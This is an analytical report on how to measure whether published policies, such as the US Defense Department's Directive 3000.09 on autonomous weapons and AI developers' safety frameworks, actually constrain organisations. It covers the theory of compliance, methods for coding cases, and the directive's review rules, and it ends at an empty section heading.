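# Measuring the Gap Between Published Autonomy Policies and Actual Practice

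## Published policies, practice and what it means for a policy to constrain

Several governments publish policies on how far a weapon may act without a human operator, and most of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish documents on when a model would be too dangerous to train or release. Outsiders can read these documents but can see little of the conduct they govern, because armed forces classify much of what they learn from testing weapons, and AI companies train and test models on their own computers. This leaves open whether an organisation does what it wrote down, and whether it would have behaved differently had it written nothing.

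The military texts go back to 2012, when the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes it as arguably the first official reference to human control over such weapons, though the directive's own wording is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Developers' safety frameworks are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish their own. Much of the content of these frameworks consists of if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example: if a developer finds that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a chemical, biological, radiological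 or nuclear weapon, then it will tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time.

Each of these texts is a declared policy, which is an organisation's published statement of how it will act. The practice record consists of the documents and events that show what the organisation did, such as contracts, test reports, releases and incidents. Compliance means acting as the policy's text requires. Constraint means that the policy causes the organisation to act differently than it would have without it. A good record of compliance does not prove constraint, because the organisation might have acted the same way without the policy.

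### Compliance without constraint

An organisation can comply fully with a rule that has no effect on what it does. This can happen when the rule's trigger, the condition that brings its requirement into force in a given case, never occurs. For example, a defence ministry might require three senior officials to approve any weapon of a certain type before engineers start work on it. If no project met the definition of that type for ten years, the ministry would have complied fully, but it would have bought the same weapons without the rule.

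Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives a real example, the whaling treaties, which for most of their history set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Reported figures showed nearly perfect compliance, though evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its own. The whale population still crashed. Raustiala calls what was missing effectiveness, the degree to which a rule produces the changes in behaviour it was meant to produce. Constraint is slightly broader, because it includes changes the rule was not meant to produce. If engineers redesign a weapon on paper so that it falls just outside the review rule, the rule has constrained them without being effective.

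The empty review log may have another explanation. Perhaps several teams wanted to build the restricted weapon, saw that they would need three signatures, and kept a human operator in the design to avoid the trouble. In that case, the rule shaped every project in the ministry, but the log would still be empty. Nobody could tell from the log alone which explanation is right. Learning what the teams would otherwise have built would require early design documents or testimony from people who took part in the design decisions.

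A policy can constrain a developer even when the developer breaks it. Suppose a developer promises to test its models every three months but tests them every five, and would have tested only once a year without the promise. The developer is out of compliance, but the promise has still more than doubled how often it tests. Raustiala argues more generally that low compliance does not by itself indicate low effectiveness, and that high compliance may even be a sign of low effectiveness.

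A policy can also start or stop constraining behavior while its text stays the same. After the Soviet Union broke up, economic collapse in its successor states cut pollution so far that they happened to comply perfectly with many environmental treaties. Raustiala uses the case to warn against judging from a single point in time, since the economies would recover and the treaties might then start to constrain them. Putnam observes in *Resurrecting Compliance* that a state doing more than a treaty's minimum can also let its conduct worsen without falling out of compliance.

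The conditions that safety frameworks set for action do get met in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model over a capability threshold. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. It is still unclear whether the companies would have added the same safeguards without the frameworks, to protect their reputations or to satisfy customers.

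In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) knew of the whaling case but still defended compliance as a fair first approximation to effectiveness, because treaties ordinarily aim to induce behaviour that will ease the problem at hand. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) were less reassured by high compliance, because it reflects which treaties states choose to write, and states can choose ones that require little. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, which is close to what it means for a policy to constrain.

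The objection from Downs and colleagues applies more strongly to these policies than to treaties. Other parties to a treaty can demand concessions, whereas a defence ministry or an AI company writes its policy largely by itself. Loose wording has also become riskier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that California's law SB 53 makes developers liable for violating their own stated commitments. That liability gives a company a reason to promise what it was going to do anyway.

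### Why text and practice part

The most influential explanation comes from sociology. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations keep acquiring offices, policies and procedures that do little to coordinate their work because having them brings legitimacy. Lawmakers, professions and the public expect a respectable organisation to have, for example, a safety programme, and an organisation that has one gains support and resources whether or not the programme helps. But general rules fit particular jobs badly, and managers who enforced them strictly would only create a public record of inconsistency. So managers leave the work to professionals, settle conflicts informally and limit inspection. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of stated rules from daily work decoupling.

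If Meyer and Rowan are right, an outsider should find goals that are vague or that measure activity instead of results. In their example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. Inspections will be ceremonial, and outside bodies will often accept credentials and ambiguous goals at face value. Organisations in the same industry will look alike on paper but differ a good deal in practice. This may be the most convenient sign, because an observer can look for it by comparing several companies. None of this requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan call the good faith involved "in no way fraudulent", and they think it may be the most reasonable way to get people to do their best under rules that do not fit.

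*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) applies this to AI. It proposes, as a hypothesis rather than a finding, that growing regulatory pressure goes along with more ethics committees, governance roles and audit procedures, but without a proportionate gain in control over decisions such as deployment.

Decoupling leaves text and practice loosely connected. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson went further and argued that the two can systematically conflict and that the conflict helps the organisation survive. His earlier article *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986) gives the example of a city that gave some groups talk, some a decision and one a building. Voters wanted large investments, but the city had money for only one. Before an election the leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a school at the top and campaigned on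 building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election they ranked it next to last. The budget a month later left it out and included four other projects. Over the following year the city built one of them, a new town hall.

In organised hypocrisy, words and actions should compensate for each other. Brunsson notes that a liberal government carried out the most extensive socialisation of Swedish industry, and suggests that talk in one direction makes it easier to act in the other. On this view, a strict declared policy is no evidence of strict practice and might even be mild evidence against it. But the same pattern can arise honestly, because the company building the most capable models also has the most reason to write the strictest rules for them.

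Power (1999), in *The Audit Society* (first published in 1997), gives reasons to expect less from auditing, the obvious remedy, than people hope. Power argues that people demand more of audits than audits can deliver, and that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine, often with harmful effects. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use Power's work to describe a hazard in AI companies, where staff may carry out the steps of risk management for their own sake while the steps lose their connection to reducing risk. They count model-focused auditing and documentation among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". Their case draws heavily on analogy with disasters in other industries, so it gives a reason to look for ritual in AI companies but doesn't show how common it is there.

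*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) makes a similar argument in economic terms. It describes an equilibrium in which firms supply visible signals rather than real mitigation, because the signals cost less and enforcement depends on evidence that others can verify. It cites research on the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House, which found that partial compliance was widespread and that companies tended to report through marketing. Where audit has become ritual, an observer should find many completed checks on whether procedures exist, far fewer on whether any risk fell, and hardly any cases in which an audit stopped or changed a project. One documented case of an audit doing so would be stronger evidence than many certificates that a policy constrains a company.

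All these accounts involve some slackness about rules, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied an organisation that followed its rules and still lost a spacecraft. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a seal failed in one of its solid rocket boosters. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan reports that the supposed safety violations conformed to the procedures of the US space agency NASA. Her reading of the documents contradicted the usual account, in which managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. For years the boosters had come back damaged from some flights. Each time, engineers treated the damage as a raised risk, analysed it, found a local cause, fixed it and classed the result as acceptable. Each decision looked sensible, but together they stretched the standard a long way, a process Vaughan calls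 the normalisation of deviance.

NASA had a review system meant to catch this. Before every launch, people from outside the engineering group challenged its analysis. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on briefings and could question only what the group presented to them. Vaughan calls this problem structural secrecy. The division of labour, hierarchy, distance and specialised language of a large organisation keep people from knowing what happens elsewhere in it, even though nobody is hiding anything. As a result, nobody in the organisation sees the sum of its deviations. After the accident, two investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found that damage was associated with cold. The data had been available before the accident, but nobody had put them on one chart.

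Where there is structural secrecy, a reviewer who checks each decision separately against the rules would pass them all. The drift becomes visible only when the files are compared in date order. Decision-making similar to that behind the Challenger launch led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and Vaughan returned to the subject in a new preface to *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015).

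### Innocent explanations

A gap between text and practice can also have other causes. Chayes and Chayes argue that departures from treaties more often have other reasons than a deliberate decision to violate. They acknowledge that a general tendency to comply is an assumption nobody can verify, and they adopt it because it is useful for improving compliance. An outsider trying to find out whether a policy constrains anyone has no such reason to start from either trust or suspicion, and would do better to ask what evidence each innocent cause would leave in the record.

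Vague drafting is the most common reason a policy fails to constrain. Firlej and Taeihagh give two reasons for it: public policy has to stay flexible as circumstances change, and some matters are too technical for policymakers, who delegate them to specialised offices that write the detailed rules. If a policy is vague because the details were delegated, the detailed rules should exist, and an observer can look for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found much discretionary language and deferred detail in developers' texts, and judged that they currently serve experimentation better than outside accountability. Missing detail is forgivable in a new document, but less so with each revision that fails to supply it.

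Implementation can also be slow. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, groups explanations for non-compliance by whether people know and understand the rule, are willing to follow it and are able to follow it. Only unwillingness looks like bad faith. The best evidence on AI companies comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. It finds that companies have increasingly adopted guidelines, toolkits and policies, but staff still lack training, organisational support and tools that fit their daily work.

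Those findings are equally consistent with slow implementation and with decoupling. Most of the studies relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average, and an interview captures one moment. A gap caused by slow implementation should shrink over time as training and staff catch up, whereas Meyer and Rowan regard loose coupling as a stable solution, which an organisation has no particular reason to leave. Deng and colleagues call for more studies that follow organisations over years, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

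Some secrecy is legitimate. Firlej and Taeihagh worked only from public documents and acknowledge that classified rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force, may contain more about what human operators must do. A developer also has good reason not to publish the details of a test of whether its system helps with biological weapons. A missing document therefore does not show that the work was never done. But decoupled organisations avoid inspection too, so legitimate secrecy and decoupling look the same from outside. It matters a great deal whether someone independent has checked the secret material and may report at least the conclusion.

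Finally, a rule written for one generation of weapons or models may make little sense for the next, and an organisation may be acting properly when it revises the rule. The timing of the revision matters. A developer that rewrites a threshold and explains why, before any model comes near it, has updated its policy. If it does the same after a model has crossed the threshold, then releases the model under the new wording, it still fully complies with its policy, but the old threshold did not prevent the release.

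## How to measure the gap

A ministry or an AI company usually keeps some of the promises in its policy, at least in some cases, and breaks others. Outsiders cannot judge whether it kept many of the rest. Measuring the gap therefore means splitting the policy into single obligations and following each one through the cases it covers. Political scientists have worked out how to split policies this way, and scholars of international law have argued for thirty years over what a compliance rate proves.

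### From text to coded cases

The first step is to divide the policy text into obligations that an organisation could keep or break separately. *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) sets out a method for this. One example is a rule that organic farmers must commit to farming standards and accept regular reviews, which the codebook splits into two statements because a farmer could do one without the other.

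The coder then records the parts of each obligation. *IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for this kind of coding, gives the example of a traffic rule that drivers must stop their vehicle in front of the stop line when the light is red. The actor is the driver, the required act is stopping, and "must" gives the strength of the wording. The red light is the trigger, and the stop line limits where the driver may stop. Frantz and Siddiki also record any sanction. If a rule has no stated trigger, they treat it as applying under all conditions.

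Definitions need coding too, because a ministry can make a review rule ineffective by defining the reviewed weapon narrowly. Exceptions may appear far from the rule they limit. In another farming example from Frantz and Siddiki, one statement bans genetically modified seeds and a much later one exempts traces of modified material. A narrow reading considers only the statement itself, while a wide reading also follows its links to the rest of the text. Frantz and Siddiki want researchers to choose between the two before coding begins. A study of compliance needs the wide reading, because a coder who misses an exemption will record breaches that never happened.

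Coders should count strongly and weakly worded obligations separately, because an organisation cannot break a rule that it "may" run extra tests. If they were counted together, a company could raise its compliance rate by adding more rules of this kind.

Before looking at any conduct, the coder writes down what evidence would show that the organisation kept or broke the obligation. Here is how the record might look for the invented defence ministry with the three-signature rule:

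| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | The project office |
| Trigger | The project meets the ministry's definition of the restricted weapon |
| Required act | Get written approval from three senior officials before engineers start work |
| Exception | The minister may waive the review in writing |
| Strength of wording | "Must" |
| Evidence of keeping it | An approval or waiver dated before the first development contract |
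| Evidence of breaking it | A development contract dated before any approval or waiver |

Someone who looks at the conduct before deciding what evidence would count can nearly always find something to support the verdict they favour. They may, for example, take a press release about responsible development as proof of a review. Deciding on the evidence first also reveals which obligations no public document could show were met.

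The next step is to collect the evidence and record who produced each item. The falsified Soviet whaling figures show the risk of relying on an organisation's own reports. Because policies change, the coder judges each case against the version in force when it occurred.

Finally, the coder marks each case as kept, broken, not triggered or unknown. If a ministry classifies its approvals, a case with no visible approval is unknown. "Not triggered" also needs evidence, such as a specification showing that the weapon falls outside the definition.

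*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) shows how much labour coding the texts alone can take. Claude models located candidate provisions and proposed codes, and a researcher checked each one. Records flagged as low-confidence needed a second researcher. The team stored every provision verbatim in its original language so that others could audit the coding. Its codebook went through fourteen major versions, partly in response to decisions the coders had to make as they worked. After a revision like that, coders need to review their earlier cases, or they could code the same conduct as compliant under one version and as a breach under another.

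### Whether coders agree

Words such as "appropriate" leave room for judgement, so at least two people should code the same cases independently. The simplest check is the share of cases on which they agree, but two coders who mark almost everything as kept will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two values mean the same for Krippendorff's alpha, which *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses to compare several human coders.

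Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be low even when coders agree on most cases. Suppose two coders judge 100 cases. Both mark 90 as kept and 2 as broken, and they disagree on the other 8, with each coder marking 4 of them as kept. They agree on 92% of cases, but chance alone would produce about 89%, so kappa is only 0.29. If their 92 agreed cases had divided evenly between kept and broken, kappa would have been 0.84. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, had the same problem. Most of its incidents fell into a single category, and its kappas were between 0.32 and 0.47. It recommends reading kappa together with the raw agreement rate. The problem will arise with any policy that an organisation nearly always keeps.

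The agreement figure to publish is the one measured before coders discuss the cases. Coders usually settle their disagreements by discussion or a ruling, and agreement measured afterwards means much less. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which examines how language models respond to pushy users, alpha among three human coders was 0.46 at first and 0.79 after adjudication. The paper attributes the higher figure largely to the consistency of one person's rulings.

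Agreement between language models is even weaker evidence. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports kappas of 0.67 to 0.80 between models, but only 0.46 to 0.52 between models and human coders. Models may agree because they share a misreading. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) warns that human coders can also agree because they share an overly conservative interpretation. For example, two former officials from the same ministry might both read a loose waiver clause the way the ministry did.

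### Four measures and their ranges

Once the cases are coded, four rates describe how a rule works in practice. In an invented example, a ministry ran 50 weapon projects, and 20 triggered the review rule. Twelve of those complied, 3 did not, and the outcome for the other 5 is unknown. Four of the 12 complied by obtaining a waiver. The rule led engineers to redesign or delay 2 of the 12 and made no difference to the other 10.

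| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | Share of all cases that trigger the rule | 40% |
| Waiver rate | Share of triggered cases with a valid waiver | 20% to 45% |
| Compliance rate | Share of triggered cases that meet the policy's requirements | 60% to 85% |
| Constraint rate | Share of triggered cases in which the policy changed the outcome | 10% to 35% |

The ranges come from the unknown cases. If all five were breaches, the ministry complied in 12 of 20 cases, or 60%. If it complied in all five, the figure is 17 of 20, or 85%. Dropping the unknown cases gives 12 of 15, or 80%, but assumes that they resemble the known ones. An office that skipped a review has more reason than most to withhold its file. Evidence about the unknown cases would narrow the range by five percentage points for each case resolved, while more data on other projects would not narrow it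 at all.

The constraint rate works the same way. The rule is known to have changed 2 of 20 outcomes, and if it also changed all five unknown ones, the total is 7 of 20, or 35%. This assumes that the rule made no difference to the three breaches. An office that started work before getting approval might still have added a test because it expected a review. If the coder could not rule that out for any of the three, the top of the range would be 50%.

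A waiver counts as compliance if the right official signed it in time and on permitted grounds, because the policy itself allows such waivers. A waiver signed late or by the wrong official is a breach. Even with a valid waiver, the project normally goes ahead just as it would have without the rule, so the waiver adds nothing to constraint. If the minister validly waived all 20 reviews, compliance would be 100% and no weapon would have faced a review. But if a minister grants a waiver only on condition of extra testing, or a team drops a feature because it doubts it would get a waiver, those changes count as constraint.

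Outsiders may not even know which cases triggered the rule. If 6 of the ministry's other 30 projects might have met the definition, the trigger rate lies between 40% and 52%, and the range for the compliance rate widens to 46–88%.

Each of these rates covers a single obligation. An average over a whole policy can hide the most important breach, since a company that kept ten promises about paperwork and broke its one promise to halt a release would score 91%.

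### What a high compliance rate can prove

Downs and colleagues illustrate their case against compliance rates with a school orchestra. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments likewise seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so counting violations doesn't show how demanding the treaty was.

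The examples come mostly from arms control and the environment. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none. The second allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the emissions cuts under the Montreal Protocol, which covers gases that damage the ozone layer, came before ratification.

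Downs and colleagues object to the lesson other scholars drew from shallow treaties, that treaties work well without enforcement, rather than to the treaties themselves. In their model of two countries cutting tariffs, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal as the cuts deepen. With the values they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A good record on easy promises is therefore weak evidence of how an organisation would treat a hard one.

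Some treaties do not fit the argument well, such as the strategic arms reduction agreements, which cut warheads by 40% with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet collapse had already changed what both sides would have done without a treaty. That may be right, but it shows how easily a sceptic can explain away a deep agreement when the baseline is open to argument.

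Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, gives two reasons why a treaty that governments often break may still influence them. Some governments join expecting to fall short, because they want outside pressure on themselves or their successors. Others break a rule to renegotiate what it means. Neither reason shows that a policy influences an organisation that keeps it without effort.

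The most direct test concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, in which countries promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) reports that among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% before signing, starting about four years ahead. The IMF had been encouraging countries to sign once they were ready. Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. After correcting statistically for unobserved reasons to sign, von Stein concluded that the promise itself did little to constrain countries.

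In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. The governments that sign are those that expect to comply, but signing means they lose more reputation if they back out when times get hard. Reforms made before signing may also be an effect of the treaty, if governments changed their policies so that they could sign safely. Von Stein's method had cut the estimated effect from 27 points to 13, but Simmons and Hopkins traced most of the drop to other modelling choices, above all how to account for the time since a country's last restriction. When they matched signatories with similar countries that had not signed, the effect was close to the original estimate.

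So Downs and colleagues give a reason to look for evidence of constraint, but they don't show that constraint is absent. The dispute also suggests that statistics may not settle the matter. Both sides had thirty years of data on up to 133 countries, and the answer still depended on modelling choices. There is far less data on AI developers, because only a few have published frameworks, and only for a few years. This makes detailed evidence from single cases more valuable.

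### Standing in for the missing counterfactual

Nobody can observe how a ministry would have acted in the same year without its rule. Downs and colleagues suggest two substitutes, the situation when the organisation made the promise and the trend before it, and admit that both are crude.

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its practice than published statements. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but ships exceeded the limit many times over. Regulators then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which raised costs and took up cargo space. Almost all owners complied, because ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The tanks are good evidence that the rule and its enforcement changed conduct, because owners would be unlikely to give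 up cargo space without a reason. An ethics page on a company's website costs almost nothing, so it doesn't provide this kind of evidence.

Even a refusal, delay or redesign that sets an organisation back may have a cause other than the rule, such as a customer's demand, a new law or engineering trouble. To count it, the coder needs a dated plan from before the change, a later plan that differs, and a record connecting the difference to the rule. An organisation might also propose something it never meant to build and then withdraw it for show, so money already spent on the abandoned plan makes the case more convincing.

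When an organisation drops a rule, its later conduct can show how much the rule had constrained it. Raustiala describes how Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. In the first months, the share of drivers going over 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5%. Most residents drove much as before, and many of the fastest drivers came from other states, perhaps because they had heard about the change. The old limit had apparently constrained only a small minority. Similarly, when a developer deletes a commitment, an observer can check whether its practice changes over the next few releases, though habits formed under the rule may persist after it is gone.

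Comparing developers that have a framework with those that don't can mislead, because careful developers may be more likely to write one. Matching similar developers would help, but most leading developers now have a framework, so there are few suitable matches. An alternative is to compare how a single company handles the risks its framework covers with how it handles similar risks outside it. The comparison should also start well before publication. A developer that added safeguards a year before its framework appeared may have been writing down existing habits or preparing to comply with the framework, and only its internal plans could show which.

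### Which cases become public

All these measures assume that the known cases are a fair sample, which is seldom true. Suppose an organisation complied with a rule in 80 of the 100 cases that triggered it and broke it in the other 20. If journalists uncover 10 of the breaches but report only 4 of the cases where it complied, compliance appears to be 29%. If the organisation instead publicises 40 of the cases where it complied and only one breach leaks, compliance appears to be 98%.

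Coding the rest as unknown guards against both errors, but the observer needs to know there were 100 cases to calculate a range. The first record then gives a range of 4% to 90%, and the second gives 40% to 99%. Both ranges contain the true figure of 80%, but they are too wide to be of much use.

Downs and colleagues argue that selection should distort a set of violations less than a set of treaties, because organisations break demanding rules more often than easy ones. Known breaches can therefore help to show which obligations are demanding, but somebody has to discover them first. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, one Japanese warship weighed 95% more than announced, and one historian says the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

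The best protection against selection bias is to start from a list that somebody compiled for another purpose, such as every weapon programme in a budget or every model a developer released in a given year, and to search equally hard for evidence on each entry. If that is too much work, a random sample from the list is better than a collection of famous cases. Even a complete list of this kind omits models that a developer held back and weapons that officials refused at the proposal stage. A policy may have had the most effect in those cases, but usually only people inside the organisation can count them.

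## What Directive 3000.09 requires and what is known of its reviews

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), specifies which officials must approve certain weapons, when they must do so and what they must check. An outsider can fairly easily split it into separate obligations. Finding cases to test against those obligations is harder, because the department has disclosed almost nothing about which weapons the officials approved or refused.

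### How the directive sorts weapons

An office planning a new weapon must first determine whether the directive covers it. The directive excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, mines, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by wire or laser.

The directive classifies a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though its software may still find and track possible targets, time the shot and steer the missile. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone that an operator sends against one tank column is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same drone sent to find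 and destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous.

A weapon is autonomous if it can choose its own targets and semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets an operator has chosen, so a weapon able to choose targets could meet both definitions. The directive's flow chart exempts a weapon from senior review if its only intended use is semi-autonomous. An armed service could perhaps buy a drone with the software for full autonomy, record that operators will always pick the targets, and skip the review. Commanders would then need senior approval before using the drone any other way, but outsiders could not easily tell whether they had complied.

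Several kinds of autonomous weapon are also exempt from senior review. Here is how the text would sort some invented weapons:

| Weapon | How the directive treats it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone sent against a tank column that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Ship's gun that fires on a wave of incoming missiles unless the crew stops it | Autonomous, but supervised and defending a crewed ship against equipment | No |
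| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat against attacking drones | Autonomous, but supervised and defending an uncrewed vessel against equipment | No |
| Gun that fires by itself on people approaching a base | Autonomous, with people as targets | Yes |
| Device that jams enemy drones without an operator's input | Autonomous, but using non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| Sea mine | Outside the directive | No |

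The directive makes the Pentagon's acquisition chief responsible for guidance under which offices document the reason for each exemption, before formal development and again before fielding. A coder would need those records to mark a case as "not triggered". A working group of officials from across the department can advise whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or agency asks.

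### Duties that apply to every covered weapon

A weapon that is not subject to senior review still has to meet the directive's design and testing requirements. Testers must try it under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must finish each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and lawyers must review the weapon. Later changes can require new tests.

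Some of these duties, such as the duty to conduct a legal review, are easy to check for anyone with the files. Others leave the standard to the department. For example, testing must be "rigorous" and give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. Under the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing.

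### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive requires every weapon it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". A US government white paper from August 2018 said the word is deliberately flexible because no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon, every kind of warfare or even every function within one weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes that explanation and adds that human judgment requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it.

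Specialists often describe autonomy by the human's role. A human "in the loop" selects the targets. A human "on the loop" watches the weapon and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets on its own. The directive allows all three, some only after senior review. A rule requiring a human in the loop would therefore forbid the weapons that the review exists to approve. Under the directive, someone can exercise judgment by assessing an area, deciding that the weapon can operate there lawfully and launching it. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that the requirement for human judgment does not mean that a human is in the loop.

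Pentagon officials have sometimes described their own policy differently. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may be a fair account of how the armed forces have behaved, but the directive contains no such rule. The practice the official describes is stricter than the declared policy, so the armed forces could abandon it and still comply.

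The directive's lack of a human-in-the-loop requirement became important in early 2026, when the Pentagon reportedly pressed AI companies to allow use of their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons because, its chief executive Dario Amodei said, current systems were not reliable enough. If the directive had required a human in the loop, Anthropic's condition would have added little to the department's existing restrictions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department is not publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

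The word "appropriate" is of little use to an outsider measuring compliance, because almost any arrangement might be appropriate to some weapon. The directive's procedural requirements are more useful, because a coder with access could check whether operators received training, or whether tests showed that the weapon stayed within the area its commander set.

### Approval before development and again before fielding

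An autonomous weapon without an exemption needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval requires the agreement of the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. If either review ends without approval, under the flow chart, the department must not develop or field the weapon.

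The first review deals mainly with designs and plans. The officials verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that a testing plan exists and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, tests must have shown, for example, that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A system for monitoring changes in how and where forces use the weapon must also be in place.

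The first review comes fairly late, just before formal development. For the largest programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to move from maturing the technology to full engineering. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review. A laboratory could therefore build and test an early prototype before anyone had to apply for approval, and by then the department might have spent a lot of money on it. The definition of fielding is stricter and covers any operational use, including use of a prototype, but not tests, exercises or experiments.

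An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Someone has to judge whether a change is that large, and a weapon with frequent software updates could require that judgment every few months.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for waivers or require anyone to publish them. A waiver covers only the senior review, so the general duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply.

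### What changed in 2023, and the argument over the directive

Garamone (2023) wrote in the official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the policy was unchanged and that the update reflected advances in technology, changes in the department's structure and a different security environment. The new version created the working group and tied the use of AI in weapons to the department's 2020 AI ethics principles. It also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This may prove to be the most important change, because it takes more weapons out of senior review just as armed forces are buying more uncrewed craft.

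The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive came out, described a weapon that needs no further intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 definition says only "an operator", but that still means a human, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that work without meaningful human control, considers the directive inadequate because it sets terms for developing autonomous weapons instead of prohibiting them, and because the Department of Defense can amend or waive it. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban. The US government opposes a ban. In a March 2018 white paper, it argued that automated identification and tracking of targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk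 to civilians.

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office at the time of the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense that one aim of the update was to make sure people inside and outside the Pentagon understood the policy in the same way (*DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*, 2023). News reports have often described the directive as a ban, which it has never been.

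Clear rules answer only part of the criticism. Human Rights Watch would still object to a clear policy that allowed autonomous weapons. Anyone willing to accept these weapons under careful supervision would need to know how demanding the reviews are. Horowitz was better placed than most to know, because requests for senior review go to the office he directed, but the public can't see that office's files.

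### What the Pentagon has disclosed about reviews

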